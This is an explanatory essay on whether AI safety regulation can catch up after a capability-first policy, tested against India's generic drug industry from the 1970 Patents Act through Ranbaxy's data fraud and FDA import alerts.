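# Can AI regulation catch up after a capability-first strategy? The test of India's generic drug industry

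## What it means for regulation to catch up

A capability-first strategy is a government policy of building up an industry's skill and size before imposing binding safety rules on it. Governments choose it when they fear that early rules would leave them with no industry to regulate, and they usually mean to add the rules later. Imposing safety rules, inspection and penalties on an industry that is already large is called retrofitting oversight. The strategy only postpones safety if retrofitting works; otherwise it gives up more safety than its supporters intended.

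Several governments, including India's, now face this question over artificial intelligence. In November 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology saw no need for a separate AI law. By July 2026, according to Pattanaik's *From Guidelines to Law* (2026), the country's IT secretary thought it was probably time to consider one. Pattanaik calls acquiring AI capability the easier half of the problem, and says building the legal framework to govern it is slower and more contested.

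India has already been through this sequence with medicines. Its generic drug industry grew quickly after a 1970 patent law let local firms copy foreign drugs. Quality failures followed, US regulators blocked imports from some of the factories, and India's own reform is still unfinished as of December 2026. This history provides half a century of evidence on whether a state can add oversight after an industry has grown.

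### Neither lawlessness nor preparation

A country can put capability first and still have laws. India's Drugs and Cosmetics Act, which defines substandard medicines, dates from 1940. A capability-first strategy is distinguished by where the state puts its effort. India's 2002 drug policy is a clear example. According to *The quality challenge for generic medicines in India* (Abrol, John and Singh, 2026), it offered large firms tax holidays and research money and removed some licensing requirements, but included no penalties for non-compliance.

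A capability-first strategy also differs from a settled preference for light regulation. The writer Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation" in AI, under which the government enforces existing law and leaves the rest largely to voluntary standards. Unlike a government with that view, one that puts capability first plans to add rules later, so it makes sense to ask whether it did.

A third policy looks much the same from the outside. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to hold off on heavy AI rules while building the institutions, information channels and legal powers to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They argue that hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible powers takes years, so a state that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late. Real governments can fall between the two policies. Britain set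 up the world's first AI Safety Institute, yet *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, finds a strong temptation to put off regulation until the technology's path becomes clearer.

### Why a patient cannot judge a pill

A generic drug is a copy of a medicine with the same active ingredient, sold without the originator's brand. To win approval in the United States, it must also match the original in strength, form and route into the body, according to *Generic Drug Facts*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must also be bioequivalent, meaning that it delivers the ingredient to the bloodstream at nearly the same rate and in nearly the same amount. Its maker does not have to repeat the original animal and human trials, which is much of the reason it is cheap. Competition also lowers prices, and the FDA associates a single generic competitor with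 price cuts of 30% and five competitors with cuts of nearly 85%. Indian usage is looser. Abrol and colleagues count any off-patent medicine as a generic, including the many that Indian companies sell under their own brand names.

Price cuts on that scale push makers to save money, and the buyer cannot see where they saved it. Economists call such a product a credence good, meaning that the buyer may be unable to judge its quality even after using it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace the term to Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who in 1973 added it to an older classification. That classification covered goods that buyers can inspect before purchase, such as clothes, and goods whose quality they learn through use, such as wine.

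The term "credence good" has two meanings in the literature. Sometimes the buyer does not know what he needs, as when a mechanic recommends a repair. In other cases he knows what he wants but cannot tell whether he got it, as with organic food. Medicines mostly fit the second meaning. The patient knows which medicine the doctor prescribed, but he cannot see how much active ingredient the tablet holds or which impurities it contains. If he stays ill, the cause may be a weak tablet, a wrong diagnosis or a stubborn illness, and if he recovers, he might have done so without the drug. *Drug Quality and Safety Issues in India*, from the Delhi research institute ICRIER, applies the term directly to medicines, as goods whose quality buyers can rarely establish even after taking them.

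Buyers can judge drug quality to some extent, though. *The Market for High-Quality Medicine* found that when chain pharmacies arrived in Hyderabad, drug quality at the existing shops rose by 5 percent in relative terms and prices there fell by 2 percent. Customers partly inferred the improvement in quality.

Dulleck and colleagues used a laboratory market with 936 participants to test whether competition or reputation could do a regulator's job. They varied whether sellers had to supply adequate quality (liability), whether buyers could check what they had received, whether sellers could build a reputation, and whether buyers could choose among sellers. Liability made a large difference, while checking had a minor effect at best and reputation had little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often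 supplied too little quality. The sellers diagnosed the buyer's problem, as a mechanic does, so the result applies to drug factories only by analogy. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that price competition among generic makers will protect quality by itself.

### What a drug regulator does

A drug regulator judges quality on the patient's behalf. Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues, most of them at the World Health Organization (WHO), list eight core functions of a regulator in *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool* (2020). Licensing factories, inspecting them and testing their products matter most here. A regulator must also be able to punish, and WHO (2019) guidance ties a factory's licence to good practice and expects the regulator to have the power to suspend or revoke it.

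Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules on how a drug factory must be built, run, tested and documented. Regulators need these rules because testing finished tablets misses too many defects. The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in every thousand were bad, the batch would contain 2,000 bad tablets, but a random sample of 100 would include none of them about nine times in ten. GMP therefore covers the premises, equipment calibration, staff training and the reliability of each process.

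A factory can break manufacturing rules and still make sound tablets. US law treats any drug made in breach of good manufacturing practice as "adulterated", even if nothing is wrong with it, and the FDA can ask a court to seize the drugs or stop the violations without direct evidence of a defect. If a regulator had to prove each defect before acting, it would often have to wait until patients fell ill.

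Few countries have all of this working well. In 2020, WHO rated only 50 of its 194 member states as having mature drug regulators, and 99 were at the lowest of four levels. WHO normally sets a regulator's overall level by its weakest function, so excellent laboratories do not make up for poor inspection.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known account of this general problem is David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is entrenched and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason why control becomes difficult. The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate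 and go to identifiable people, while its harms are delayed and spread widely, so groups with an interest in continuing form early.

Collingridge saw other obstacles too. Competition between firms or between states narrows the options considered, experts defend the technology they work on, and large, capital-heavy systems are slow to change. He did not think the dilemma insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out against fatalistic readings. He advised keeping several options open and preferring decisions with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves wrong.

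Regulation has done better since 1980 than the starkest version of the dilemma would predict. Parson gives the example of cars. Industrial countries put millions of dirty ones on the road before they began to clean them up, but control did catch up. He finds that this happens most readily where people already understand how a technology does harm, even if the technology is new. It is harder where the mechanism of harm is newly discovered, where the harm depends on how people respond, or where the technology is diffuse and hard to define. He puts AI in that last group. He adds that catching up succeeds only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible.

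In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of specialists on European AI policy, most respondents expected AI to develop too fast over the next decade for governments to keep up. One disagreed, calling the idea that regulation always lags an old argument and "not universally true".

### Four conditions and a lag

"Caught up" needs a stricter meaning than "passed a law". Oversight of an industry has caught up when four conditions hold:

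1. Binding rules exist. Every maker must obey them now, under a deadline that has passed.
2. Inspectors are able to find breaches, which takes enough staff, with the skill and legal access to see what happens inside the factory.
3. The state applies penalties, and makers who break the rules lose money, licences or liberty in practice.
4. Products are safer for all buyers, including poor ones and those in countries with weak regulators.

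A rule can fail the first condition even after it is published. India issued stricter factory rules around the start of 2024 but repeatedly extended the deadline for smaller firms. Abrol and colleagues report that in March 2026, factories that did not meet the new standard were still making medicines alongside those that did.

Lag is the time from when a harm becomes known to when one of the four conditions is met. An industry therefore has four lags, which can differ by decades. Lag is counted from when the harm becomes known because it would be unfair to hold a government responsible for a danger nobody had noticed.

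In an invented country, workshops make bicycle helmets. In year 0 a coroner finds that a cheap helmet shattered in a minor fall. In year 6 parliament passes a strength standard that binds every workshop at once, so the lag for binding rules is six years. But the ministry has nine inspectors for 3,000 workshops, and none of them has equipment to test a helmet. A newspaper pays a laboratory to test helmets and names eleven failing brands. The ministry sends eleven letters but closes no workshops. Workshops that export make sound helmets because foreign buyers test them, while local cyclists still buy the old kind. In year 15, only the lag for binding rules has ended, and the other three continue.

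### The argument under test

The case for learning about AI from Indian drugs can be set out in five premises:

1. India's generic drug industry grew under permissive rules.
2. Serious quality failures followed.
3. The permissive rules were among the causes of those failures.
4. Later oversight met the four conditions, or it did not.
5. AI resembles drugs in the respects that mattered.

India's generic drug industry is a precedent that supports governments putting AI capability first if its oversight met the conditions, and a warning to them if it did not.

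The historical record can settle the first two premises. The causal claim is harder to settle, since failures that came after permissive rules may have had other causes. Abrol and colleagues attribute the failures in large part to the structure of the industry. Large firms passed production for the home market to small contractors on thin margins, and the whole industry came to depend on raw materials from China. On that view, stricter inspection alone would have prevented less than its advocates suppose. But this is only partly a rival explanation, because they trace the industry's structure to the 2002 policy, which was itself an attempt to grow first.

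The finding about the four conditions will be dated, because oversight that falls short in 2026 may still succeed later. Evidence of a long delay is different from evidence of permanent failure. No published study appears to compare drugs and AI in full, so the resemblance between them is inferred.

Weak tablets and poisonous ingredients were familiar hazards before India's generic drug industry took off, so its regulators faced mainly the later half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is hard to control once it is entrenched. AI regulators also face the earlier half, that a new technology's harms are hard to foresee. Drugs should therefore be the easier case, so a failure in India should worry AI regulators a good deal, while a success would offer them only modest comfort.

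India's case can show either that late regulation can catch up, if the country meets the four conditions, or that it doesn't reliably do so within a few decades, if the country falls short. One case isn't enough to estimate the odds for the next country or industry, and India isn't a random sample, since people study its drug industry largely because of its scandals. Comparing it with other countries that tightened their drug rules late corrects for some of that bias. The case is more useful for showing where attempts to add regulation later stall, for example whether the law or the inspectors came late.

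Nobody knows, either, what would have happened if India had regulated first. It might have had safer medicines, or fewer and more expensive ones, and patients who cannot afford a drug are harmed too. According to an industry estimate cited by the FDA, generics from all countries saved the US health system $2.2 trillion between 2009 and 2019. So even if oversight never caught up, that would not settle whether India was wrong to let the industry grow first.

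## 1970–2005: India builds a drug industry by allowing copies

At independence in 1947, foreign companies held between 80% and 90% of India's drug market, mostly through imports, according to Greene's *The Emergence of India's Pharmaceutical Industry* (2007), a staff paper of the US International Trade Commission. The new government wanted local production but had little technology of its own, so it invited foreign drug makers in and promised to treat them like Indian firms. Companies such as Glaxo and Parke Davis came, but Chaturvedi's *Policy and Technology Co-evolution in the Indian Pharmaceutical Industry* (2005) finds that they mostly imported medicines in finished or nearly finished form.

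Patent law helped them do so. Under a 1911 act inherited from British rule, an inventor could patent a medicine itself and hold exclusive rights for 16 years. Patent holders had to put their inventions to use in India, but importing the product was enough. Foreign firms held 99% of the 1,704 drug patents in India between 1947 and 1957, and some firms neither sold their drug there nor let anyone else make it. Chaturvedi's examples are the antibiotic ampicillin, which the British company Beecham launched in Europe in the early 1960s, and the heart drug propranolol from ICI, also British. A US Senate committee found in the same decade that Indian drug prices were among the highest in the world.

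The government also built its own factories. Hindustan Antibiotics started making penicillin in 1954 with help from United Nations agencies, and Indian Drugs and Pharmaceuticals Ltd (IDPL) followed in 1961 with Soviet technology. Neither met the country's needs, but they trained people who later went into business. In one survey of 200 Indian drug firms, a third had founders who once worked at IDPL.

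### What the Patents Act changed

Parliament passed a new Patents Act in September 1970, and it took effect in April 1972, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization's record, *The Patents Act, 1970* (1970). *Transfer of Technology for Successful Integration into the Global Economy* (Dhar and Rao, 2002), a United Nations case study, describes more than two decades of debate before the act, much of it about drug prices and foreign patent monopolies.

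The original text, also at WIPO, allowed inventors to patent a method of making a medicine but not the medicine itself. A patent on an ordinary article gave its owner the exclusive right to make, sell and distribute that article in India, but a patent on a process gave only the exclusive right to use the process. A competitor could therefore make the same drug by a different method without infringing the patent.

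Protection was also short. A process patent for a medicine lasted five years from grant or seven years from filing, whichever ended sooner, while most other inventions received fourteen years. Dhar and Rao put the average wait for a grant at four years. Under the Act's terms, that would leave three years of protection after the grant, but they estimate that the monopoly lasted no more than a year.

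Anyone could demand a licence to a drug patent three years after it was granted. If the parties could not agree on terms, the head of the patent office set them, and the royalty could not exceed 4% of the bulk factory price. This rule would have come too late to matter in the 1980 example. It was more important for patents that foreign firms already held under the 1911 law. These still covered the medicines themselves, but competitors could demand licences to them as soon as the Act took effect, or three years after grant if that was later. A firm that copied such a drug without a licence ran little risk, because if it was willing to take one, no court could order it to stop and it would owe at most double the royalty.

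The patent holder also had to prove any infringement (Ray, 2008, *Learning and innovation in the Indian pharmaceutical industry*). The lawyer Obhan explains in *The infringers burden in process patent suits in India* that this is difficult with a process because the infringement is hidden inside the rival's manufacturing operations. A chemist can identify the molecule in a tablet but often cannot tell how the factory made it. Courts could not order the accused firm to prove that its process was different until 2002, when Parliament allowed this in certain cases (Indian Kanoon, *Section 43 in The Patents (Amendment) Act, 2002*, 2002).

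### Making a patented molecule by another route

Reverse engineering means working backwards from a product to a method of making it. Suppose a foreign company sells an ulcer drug whose molecule has three parts, A, B and C, and holds an Indian patent on a process that joins A to B and then adds C. An Indian firm's chemists look up the molecule's structure, often in the patent itself, and work out that they can join B to C first and then add A. They adjust the solvent, temperature, reaction time, stirring and purity of the ingredients until the new route yields enough of the drug at a low enough cost. The patent doesn't cover this route, so the firm can sell the same molecule under its own brand. Real syntheses have more steps, but the legal position is the same.

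Ray distinguishes this from imitation, in which a firm reproduces the original process exactly. Imitation was legal only for drugs whose patents had expired. Many Indian firms began with imitation, then developed new processes for making patented drugs as their chemists gained experience. Chaturvedi notes that both took a fraction of the time and money needed to discover a drug.

Dhar and Rao list how long Indian firms took to follow the inventor to market. Ibuprofen went on sale abroad in 1967 and in India in 1973. Glaxo's ulcer drug ranitidine appeared in 1981 and its Indian version in 1985. The allergy drug astemizole was launched in 1986, and its Indian version followed two years later. Copying became faster over the period, though the trend is uneven.

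These dates show how quickly Indian firms could make a molecule, but not how well they made it. A new chemical route can leave different impurities in the drug, so a copy needs its own careful testing. The Patents Act determined who could make a medicine but did not address testing.

### Price controls, tariffs and the 1978 drug policy

The government added price controls in 1970 and widened them in 1979. Chaturvedi counts 18 controlled drugs in 1970 and 347 in 1979, but Dhar and Rao count 347 in 1970 and 163 in 1979. Ray agrees with Chaturvedi that coverage grew in 1979, to about 80% of the industry by value. All the counts give 74 drugs for 1995.

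The 1979 order allowed makers a mark-up of 40% on life-saving drugs, 55% on essential ones and 100% on less essential ones, and set no limit on the rest. Production shifted away from the drugs with the lowest mark-ups, and the life-saving and essential categories together fell from 21.2% of output in 1978 to 16.8% in 1980. The order also exempted firms with sales under 10 million rupees a year (about $1.2 million), and Dhar and Rao connect this exemption with the later spread of small producers.

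Drug makers' gross profits also fell, from 17.8% of sales in 1970–71 to 8.3% in 1987–88, according to central bank data on larger companies. The average for all industries fell much less, from 10.3% to 8.6%. Price controls and growing competition probably both contributed. Thinner margins gave drug makers more reason to save on quality, which patients could not see.

Other measures limited foreign competition. High tariffs and strict import licensing protected local factories until the late 1980s, according to a sector study by the Indian consumer group CUTS. A 1973 law capped foreign ownership at 40% in most companies, with exceptions for firms that used advanced technology.

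The 1978 drug policy went further and set conditions on what foreign firms could make. For every rupee of bulk drugs (active ingredients) it made, an Indian firm could make ten rupees of formulations (finished tablets and syrups), while a foreign firm could make only five. Foreign firms also had to sell half of their bulk drugs to unrelated companies, and those relying on imported ingredients had two years to start making them from basic materials. Larger foreign firms had to spend at least 4% of sales on research in India. Chaudhuri (2011), in *Multinationals and Monopolies*, credits these rules with pushing foreign firms to invest in local manufacturing, and observes that the firms began selling plants once the government withdrew the rules in the 1990s.

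Under the 1978 policy, the central government used industrial licences to decide who could build capacity. A drug factory also needed a manufacturing licence from its state government under the drug laws. India was therefore strict about which companies could expand and much looser about whether their factories could make safe medicines.

### Growth and who gained from it

Chaturvedi compares the industry a few years before the Act with the industry in 2000–01. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, so part of the growth reflects rising prices.

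| Billion rupees | 1965–66 | 2000–01 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulations produced | 1.5 | 183.5 |
| Bulk drugs produced | 0.18 | 45.3 |
| Exports | 0.03 | 87.3 |
| Imports | 0.08 | 29.8 |
| Research spending | 0.03 | 3.7 |

Dhar and Rao show output rising from $605 million in 1974–75 to $2.6 billion in 1990–91 and $4.6 billion in 1999–2000. Exports grew from 17% of production to 34% during the 1990s, and Greene puts them at $3.7 billion in 2005. The number of factories rose from about 2,500 in the mid-1970s to roughly 250 large and 8,000 small ones in the government's 1999–2000 figures.

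Foreign firms' share of the home market fell below 20% by 2005. Greene writes that most left India because they could not protect their products. Chaudhuri says instead that all the major ones stayed but kept a low profile and often held back their newest drugs. Glaxo's successor remained the largest seller of finished medicines until shortly before Chaudhuri wrote.

It is hard to say how much of this growth the patent law caused. State-owned firms had already trained chemists and managers, and tariffs and ownership limits came in at almost the same time as the law. Exports grew fastest in the 1990s, after the government had loosened many of its controls, although Dhar and Rao think the groundwork for that success was laid in the 1970s. The best evidence for the law's effect comes from individual drugs. Indian firms began selling ampicillin and propranolol, which the patent owners had kept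 out of India, soon after the Act took effect.

Patients benefited as drug prices in India fell from among the highest in the world to among the lowest. By 1990 India made all the finished medicines it needed and nearly all the bulk drugs. Patients in other countries benefited too. In 2001 the Mumbai company Cipla offered a cheap combination of HIV drugs, which it could make because India did not recognise patents on the medicines themselves. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *India's drugs industry* (2025) credits Cipla with helping to cut the yearly cost of HIV treatment in Africa from about $15,000 per patient in the 1990s to about $200 in 2005.

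### Which permissiveness was policy and which was neglect

India was permissive about patents, factory licensing and quality enforcement. The government chose its patent policy openly, after officials and politicians had argued over it for two decades. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi defended the Patents Act as a way to break foreign monopolies and give patients affordable medicines. The Act did not require India to tolerate bad drugs.

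Licensing was permissive partly by choice. The government wanted many small Indian producers and gave them reasons to enter the industry, but it does not seem to have planned how to oversee them. Bhandari, a *Business Standard* columnist, argues in *The unhealthy legacy of process patents* (2013) that nobody foresaw drug companies multiplying "till they became too numerous to regulate".

Officials were not sure how many drug factories India had. In 2003 an expert committee under the scientist R. A. Mashelkar concluded, in a report on the website of India's Department of Pharmaceuticals, that no more than 5,877 factories made bulk drugs or formulations, well below the government's figure from a few years earlier. It also counted 4,645 loan licences, which let a company make its drugs in another company's factory. The National Human Rights Commission had urged the central government in March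 1999 to examine the whole licensing system, according to an answer in India's Parliament, but the government did not set up the Mashelkar committee until January 2003.

The old patent law, which Bhandari blames for the crowding, made entry possible but did not require any state to license a factory it could not inspect. The exemption from price controls and the states' readiness to issue licences probably contributed more to the number of small firms. Thousands of small makers were already in business by 2002, which also complicates Abrol and colleagues' view that the industry's structure stems from that year's drug policy.

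Weak quality enforcement came from both choice and neglect. Ray reports that the regulator often chose to keep the standard low to encourage small producers, who might not have been able to afford sophisticated testing equipment. He also describes inadequate controls, which let firms sell medicines that fell short of even this low standard. Neglect better explains this second failure, because the government's 1986 drug policy had quality control in its title and promised good-quality essential medicines. Yet in 2003 the Mashelkar committee's interim report, covered in Down To Earth's *Stiff dose* (2003), attributed the trade in fake drugs to missing test facilities and an outdated law. Even the state-owned IDPL had produced drugs in large quantities without much quality control.

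Neglect is hard to prove because officials seldom record a decision to do nothing. But the 1986 policy shows that the government knew by then that drug quality was a problem, so the lag in India's oversight began no later than that year.

India could probably have had the patent law without weak enforcement of quality standards. Strict enforcement would have closed many small factories and might have raised some prices. But by Ray's account a limited number of large firms made most of the sales, so most of the supply would likely have survived. If so, India's medicines were cheap mainly because of the patent law and competition, and savings from poor quality control mattered less.

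The same question applies to AI, although the parallel is an inference. A government can favour its AI companies with subsidies, cheap computing or looser copyright and still regulate safety. India's record is a warning mainly for governments that also have weak safety rules or too few inspectors.

### Medicine patents return

India joined the World Trade Organization in 1995, which bound it to the agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS). The agreement required 20-year patents on medicines themselves. India had ten years to comply, and it ended its ban on medicine patents on 1 January 2005. Until then, it had to hold new patent applications in a "mailbox" and examine them from 2005.

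The return of patents was only partial. Drugs patented abroad before 1995 stayed open to copying. Indian firms already selling a drug whose patent application was in the mailbox could continue if they paid a reasonable royalty. India also refused patents on new forms of known drugs unless they worked significantly better. Greene reports that nearly 97% of the drugs made in India were off patent and so unaffected. Chaudhuri calculates that in 2010 the new drugs eligible for Indian patents made up only 1.2% of the market, though he found that some, particularly cancer drugs, sold at exorbitant prices. Foreign firms' market share rose from under 20% in March 2008 to 28% in December 2010, mainly because they bought Indian companies.

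Indian firms could no longer count on copying new foreign drugs as they appeared. Many of the largest turned to the United States and Western Europe, where patents on many widely sold medicines were about to expire. Ray had described Indian drug quality before the 1990s as loosely defined and far below international standards, though some producers were good. To sell in the United States, firms now needed factories that satisfied the FDA.

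## 2004–2025: US regulators find fraud, block imports and make exceptions

Ranbaxy Laboratories, once India's largest drug maker, was the first foreign generic company to sell in the United States. By 2012 its US sales had passed $1 billion a year. In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to federal crimes over drugs made at two of Ranbaxy's Indian plants. The FDA had no power over medicines sold in India, but it could block imports to the United States, and it did so first with Ranbaxy and later with other Indian companies.

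### How an Indian generic reaches American patients

Congress created the present approval route for generics in 1984. A generic maker files an Abbreviated New Drug Application showing that its copy matches the original and that it can make the copy reliably. *Dirty medicine*, an investigation for *Fortune* (Eban, 2013), describes how the FDA tightened the requirements after several generic companies faked data and bribed its officials in the late 1980s. Applicants then had to make three large trial runs, called exhibit batches, to prove that they could manufacture at scale. They also had to pass an inspection and hire an independent company to test bioequivalence.

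In a bioequivalence test, volunteers take the generic and the original at different times, and a laboratory compares how much of the drug reaches their blood. In a stability test, the company keeps samples in chambers that imitate different climates and checks them at intervals to learn how long the drug lasts. The FDA judges the results of these tests, but the company supplies them all. Gary Buehler, who ran the FDA's generics office for ten years, said the system "requires the ethical behavior of the applicant".

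The rules also reward speed. The first company to challenge a patent successfully gets six months without competition from other generic makers. During that time it can charge up to 80% of the brand's price, though the generic price may later fall to about 5% of the brand's. Executives used to camp in the FDA's parking lot to file first. When Ranbaxy won this right for the cholesterol drug Lipitor, it sold $600 million of its version in six months. A company that spends an extra few months on honest trial batches risks losing this exclusivity to a rival.

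### What Ranbaxy's own staff found

In 2004 WHO inspected Vimta, an Indian laboratory that had tested Ranbaxy's HIV drugs on patients. Results from different patients were identical, which is close to impossible if the tests took place. Vimta says it carried out the studies as required and did not intend them for submission outside India. Ranbaxy's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, then asked one of his managers, Dinesh Thakur, to check the company's other drugs.

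Thakur's staff compared Ranbaxy's manufacturing data with its statements to regulators, region by region. After ten days they had enough for a report to the chief executive. The company had sold 163 approved products in Brazil since 2000 and had fully and accurately tested eight of them. In Kenya, Vietnam, Peru and several other countries, it had invented all the data.

Company scientists told Thakur's staff that managers had ordered them to use the brand-name drug in place of Ranbaxy's own in bioequivalence tests. This guarantees a match because the laboratory is comparing the brand-name drug with itself. Kathy Spreen, a doctor in Ranbaxy's US office, became suspicious because the blood-level curves for two Ranbaxy drugs exactly matched those of the brand-name versions, although even two batches from one factory differ slightly. For months she asked for the underlying data, but she never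 received it.

Ranbaxy also tested small research batches, which are cheaper and easier to control, and described them in some FDA applications as full exhibit batches. After approval it went straight to commercial production, so nobody had properly tested the tablets Americans were taking. For its HIV drugs, it mixed ingredients that had failed purity tests with good ones until the blend passed. Thakur's team heard that staff had forged a written procedure, backdated it and left it overnight in a steam room to make the paper look old.

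In late 2004, Thakur's boss told a committee of the board that Ranbaxy had fabricated data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and telling regulators. The directors gave him no support, and he resigned within two days. Ranbaxy took the seven HIV drugs that Vimta had tested off WHO's approved list but did not disclose the rest. Thakur left in April 2005.

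Much of this account comes from Thakur and other former employees, but Eban also had more than 1,000 confidential company documents. Ranbaxy later admitted to less than the account alleges. Its guilty plea covered adulterated drugs from two plants, missing reports to the FDA and false statements to the agency, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* supports the central charge of invented data, as the government had found that Ranbaxy backdated tests and reported results for samples that did not exist.

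### From the first complaint to the guilty plea

In August 2005, Thakur wrote under a false name to regulators in the United States, Britain and Brazil, and to WHO, but got no reply. He then wrote to the head of the FDA, whose staff arranged a call. Ten days after the call, the agency announced that it had approved Ranbaxy's HIV drug for children. An official told Thakur that only proof of fraud could reverse the decision.

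In February 2006, FDA inspectors found that Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in northern India routinely threw away raw data, did not investigate patients' complaints, and kept stability chambers full of drug samples with no record of what they were. Ranbaxy's acne drug Sotret broke down long before its expiry date. In June the FDA stopped considering new applications from the plant, but Ranbaxy could keep selling drugs already on the market and submit applications from its other factories.

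Federal agents searched the company's New Jersey offices in February 2007. In September 2008, while Congress was investigating its slowness, the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 drugs from Paonta Sahib and from Dewas in central India. Eban found that the FDA had approved 11 of those drugs after Thakur first wrote. In February 2009 the FDA applied its rarely used Application Integrity Policy to Paonta Sahib, which required Ranbaxy to prove that its applications from the plant were truthful, instead of requiring the FDA to prove that they were not.

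In January 2012 Ranbaxy agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The decree barred it from making drugs for the US market at certain plants until those plants met US standards. Ranbaxy also had to hire outside experts to check its applications, withdraw any that contained false data, and set up an office responsible for the reliability of its data.

Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in May 2013. It paid $150 million in a criminal fine and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to the US health department inspector general's notice, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Thakur received about $48.6 million of this under a law that rewards whistleblowers, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. Prosecutors charged no current or former executive.

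The decree allowed the FDA to add other plants that failed inspection. The agency added Mohali in September 2013 and Toansa, which made active ingredients, in January 2014. At Toansa, the FDA found that when materials failed a test, staff retested them until they passed and did not report the failures. It barred Toansa 12 days after the inspection ended, but had taken nine months to bar Mohali. The Indian company Sun Pharma completed its purchase of Ranbaxy in 2015. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists a March 2017 letter allowing Mohali to resume work and a May 2023 letter finding it out of compliance again.

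### Why it took so long

An FDA team inspected Paonta Sahib in December 2004, weeks after Ranbaxy's directors heard about the fabricated data, and found nothing wrong. A second team came in February 2006 and found serious faults in five days. The plant had probably not become much worse in those 14 months, but the second team had Thakur's information and knew where to look.

Ranbaxy also had time to prepare for the 2006 visit, because the FDA gave it almost three months' notice, as was normal for foreign plants. Thakur warned the agency that senior managers had moved to the plants and were producing documents for the inspectors. The FDA had already told inspectors in an internal memo to collect records on the day they asked for them, because an informant said the company fabricated papers overnight.

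The FDA also inspected foreign plants less often and more briefly than American ones. In 2009 it inspected 40% of domestic drug plants but only 11% of foreign ones. Foreign inspections could last less than a week, while inspections of US factories came without warning and could last up to six weeks. *Frequency and Quality of Foreign FDA Inspections* reports that an official of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later pointed out that the foreign plants themselves supplied the interpreters.

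These weaknesses explain why inspectors were slow to find the fraud, but not why the FDA, which had strong evidence by February 2006, waited another two and a half years to block the drugs. An official wrote to Thakur that the agency was under heavy pressure to approve another Ranbaxy cholesterol drug as soon as exclusivity ended. Thakur's FDA contact feared that a case against such a large company might fail on a technicality. The FDA says it acted appropriately within its authority. David Nelson, a former congressional investigator, says its own rules required it to recall all of Ranbaxy's drugs and make the company resubmit every application.

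The first import block came three years and one month after Thakur's first email, and the guilty plea came seven years and nine months after it. The inspectors needed an insider to find the breach, and the agency spent most of the remaining time deciding what to do about it.

### How an import alert works

An import alert is an FDA order under which a factory's products can be held at the US border without being tested. Ranbaxy's 2008 case went through the usual steps:

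1. Inspectors visit the plant and give its managers a written list of faults, known as a Form 483. They visited Dewas and Paonta Sahib early in the year.
2. The company replies and says what it will fix. Ranbaxy sent long responses in April and May.
3. If the reply does not satisfy the FDA, it sends a warning letter. It sent two on 16 September.
4. The FDA puts the plant on the alert, and border officials can then hold its shipments. Ranbaxy's plants went on the alert the same day.
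5. The company repairs the plant, usually with outside consultants, and the FDA lifts the alert once it accepts that the plant meets US standards.

The FDA can issue an import alert without going to court, which it must do to seize drugs inside the United States. When it issued the 2008 alert, the FDA said it had no evidence that Ranbaxy had shipped defective products. Eban disputes this because the agency's own tests had found that Sotret degraded too fast. The FDA also said it would not approve new drugs from the two plants until they complied, so its actions threatened Ranbaxy's future sales as well as its current ones.

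An import alert does not remove drugs already in pharmacies. The FDA advised patients to keep taking their Ranbaxy medicines because stopping suddenly could be dangerous.

Such orders are often called export bans, but most were imposed by the buyers' regulators rather than by India. A plant on the FDA's alert could still sell to Indian patients and to any country that accepted its products. Even the stronger order against Toansa covered only ingredients for drugs that the FDA regulates.

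### When it pays to comply

A simple calculation shows how much a ban can change a company's behaviour. A company that cares only about money will follow the rules if compliance costs less than the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss if caught. The figures below are invented.

Plant A sells to the United States and would have to spend $4 million a year on proper testing, records and staff. If it cheats, inspectors have a 20% chance of catching it each year, and an import alert would cost it $50 million. Its expected loss from cheating is $10 million a year, so it complies. Plant B is smaller and sells only in India. Compliance would cost it $1 million a year. If it cheats, inspectors have a 2% chance of catching it each year, and the penalty is a short suspension that would cost it $2 million. Its expected loss from cheating is $40,000 a year, so it cheats.

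| Invented plant | Yearly cost of compliance | Yearly chance of detection | Loss if detected | Expected yearly loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with surprise inspections | $4 million | 20% | $50 million | $10 million | Comply |
| A, with three months' notice | $4 million | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | Cheat |
| A, with most of its drugs exempt from a ban | $4 million | 20% | $15 million | $3 million | Cheat |
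| B, which sells only in India | $1 million | 2% | $2 million | $40,000 | Cheat |

Plant B would cheat at this penalty unless inspectors had at least a 50% chance of catching it each year. Plant A complies only while both detection and the penalty stay high. Delay weakens the penalty too. At a 10% interest rate, a $50 million loss eight years from now is equivalent to losing about $23 million today. If shortcuts also help a company file first, the company gains more from cheating than the money it saves.

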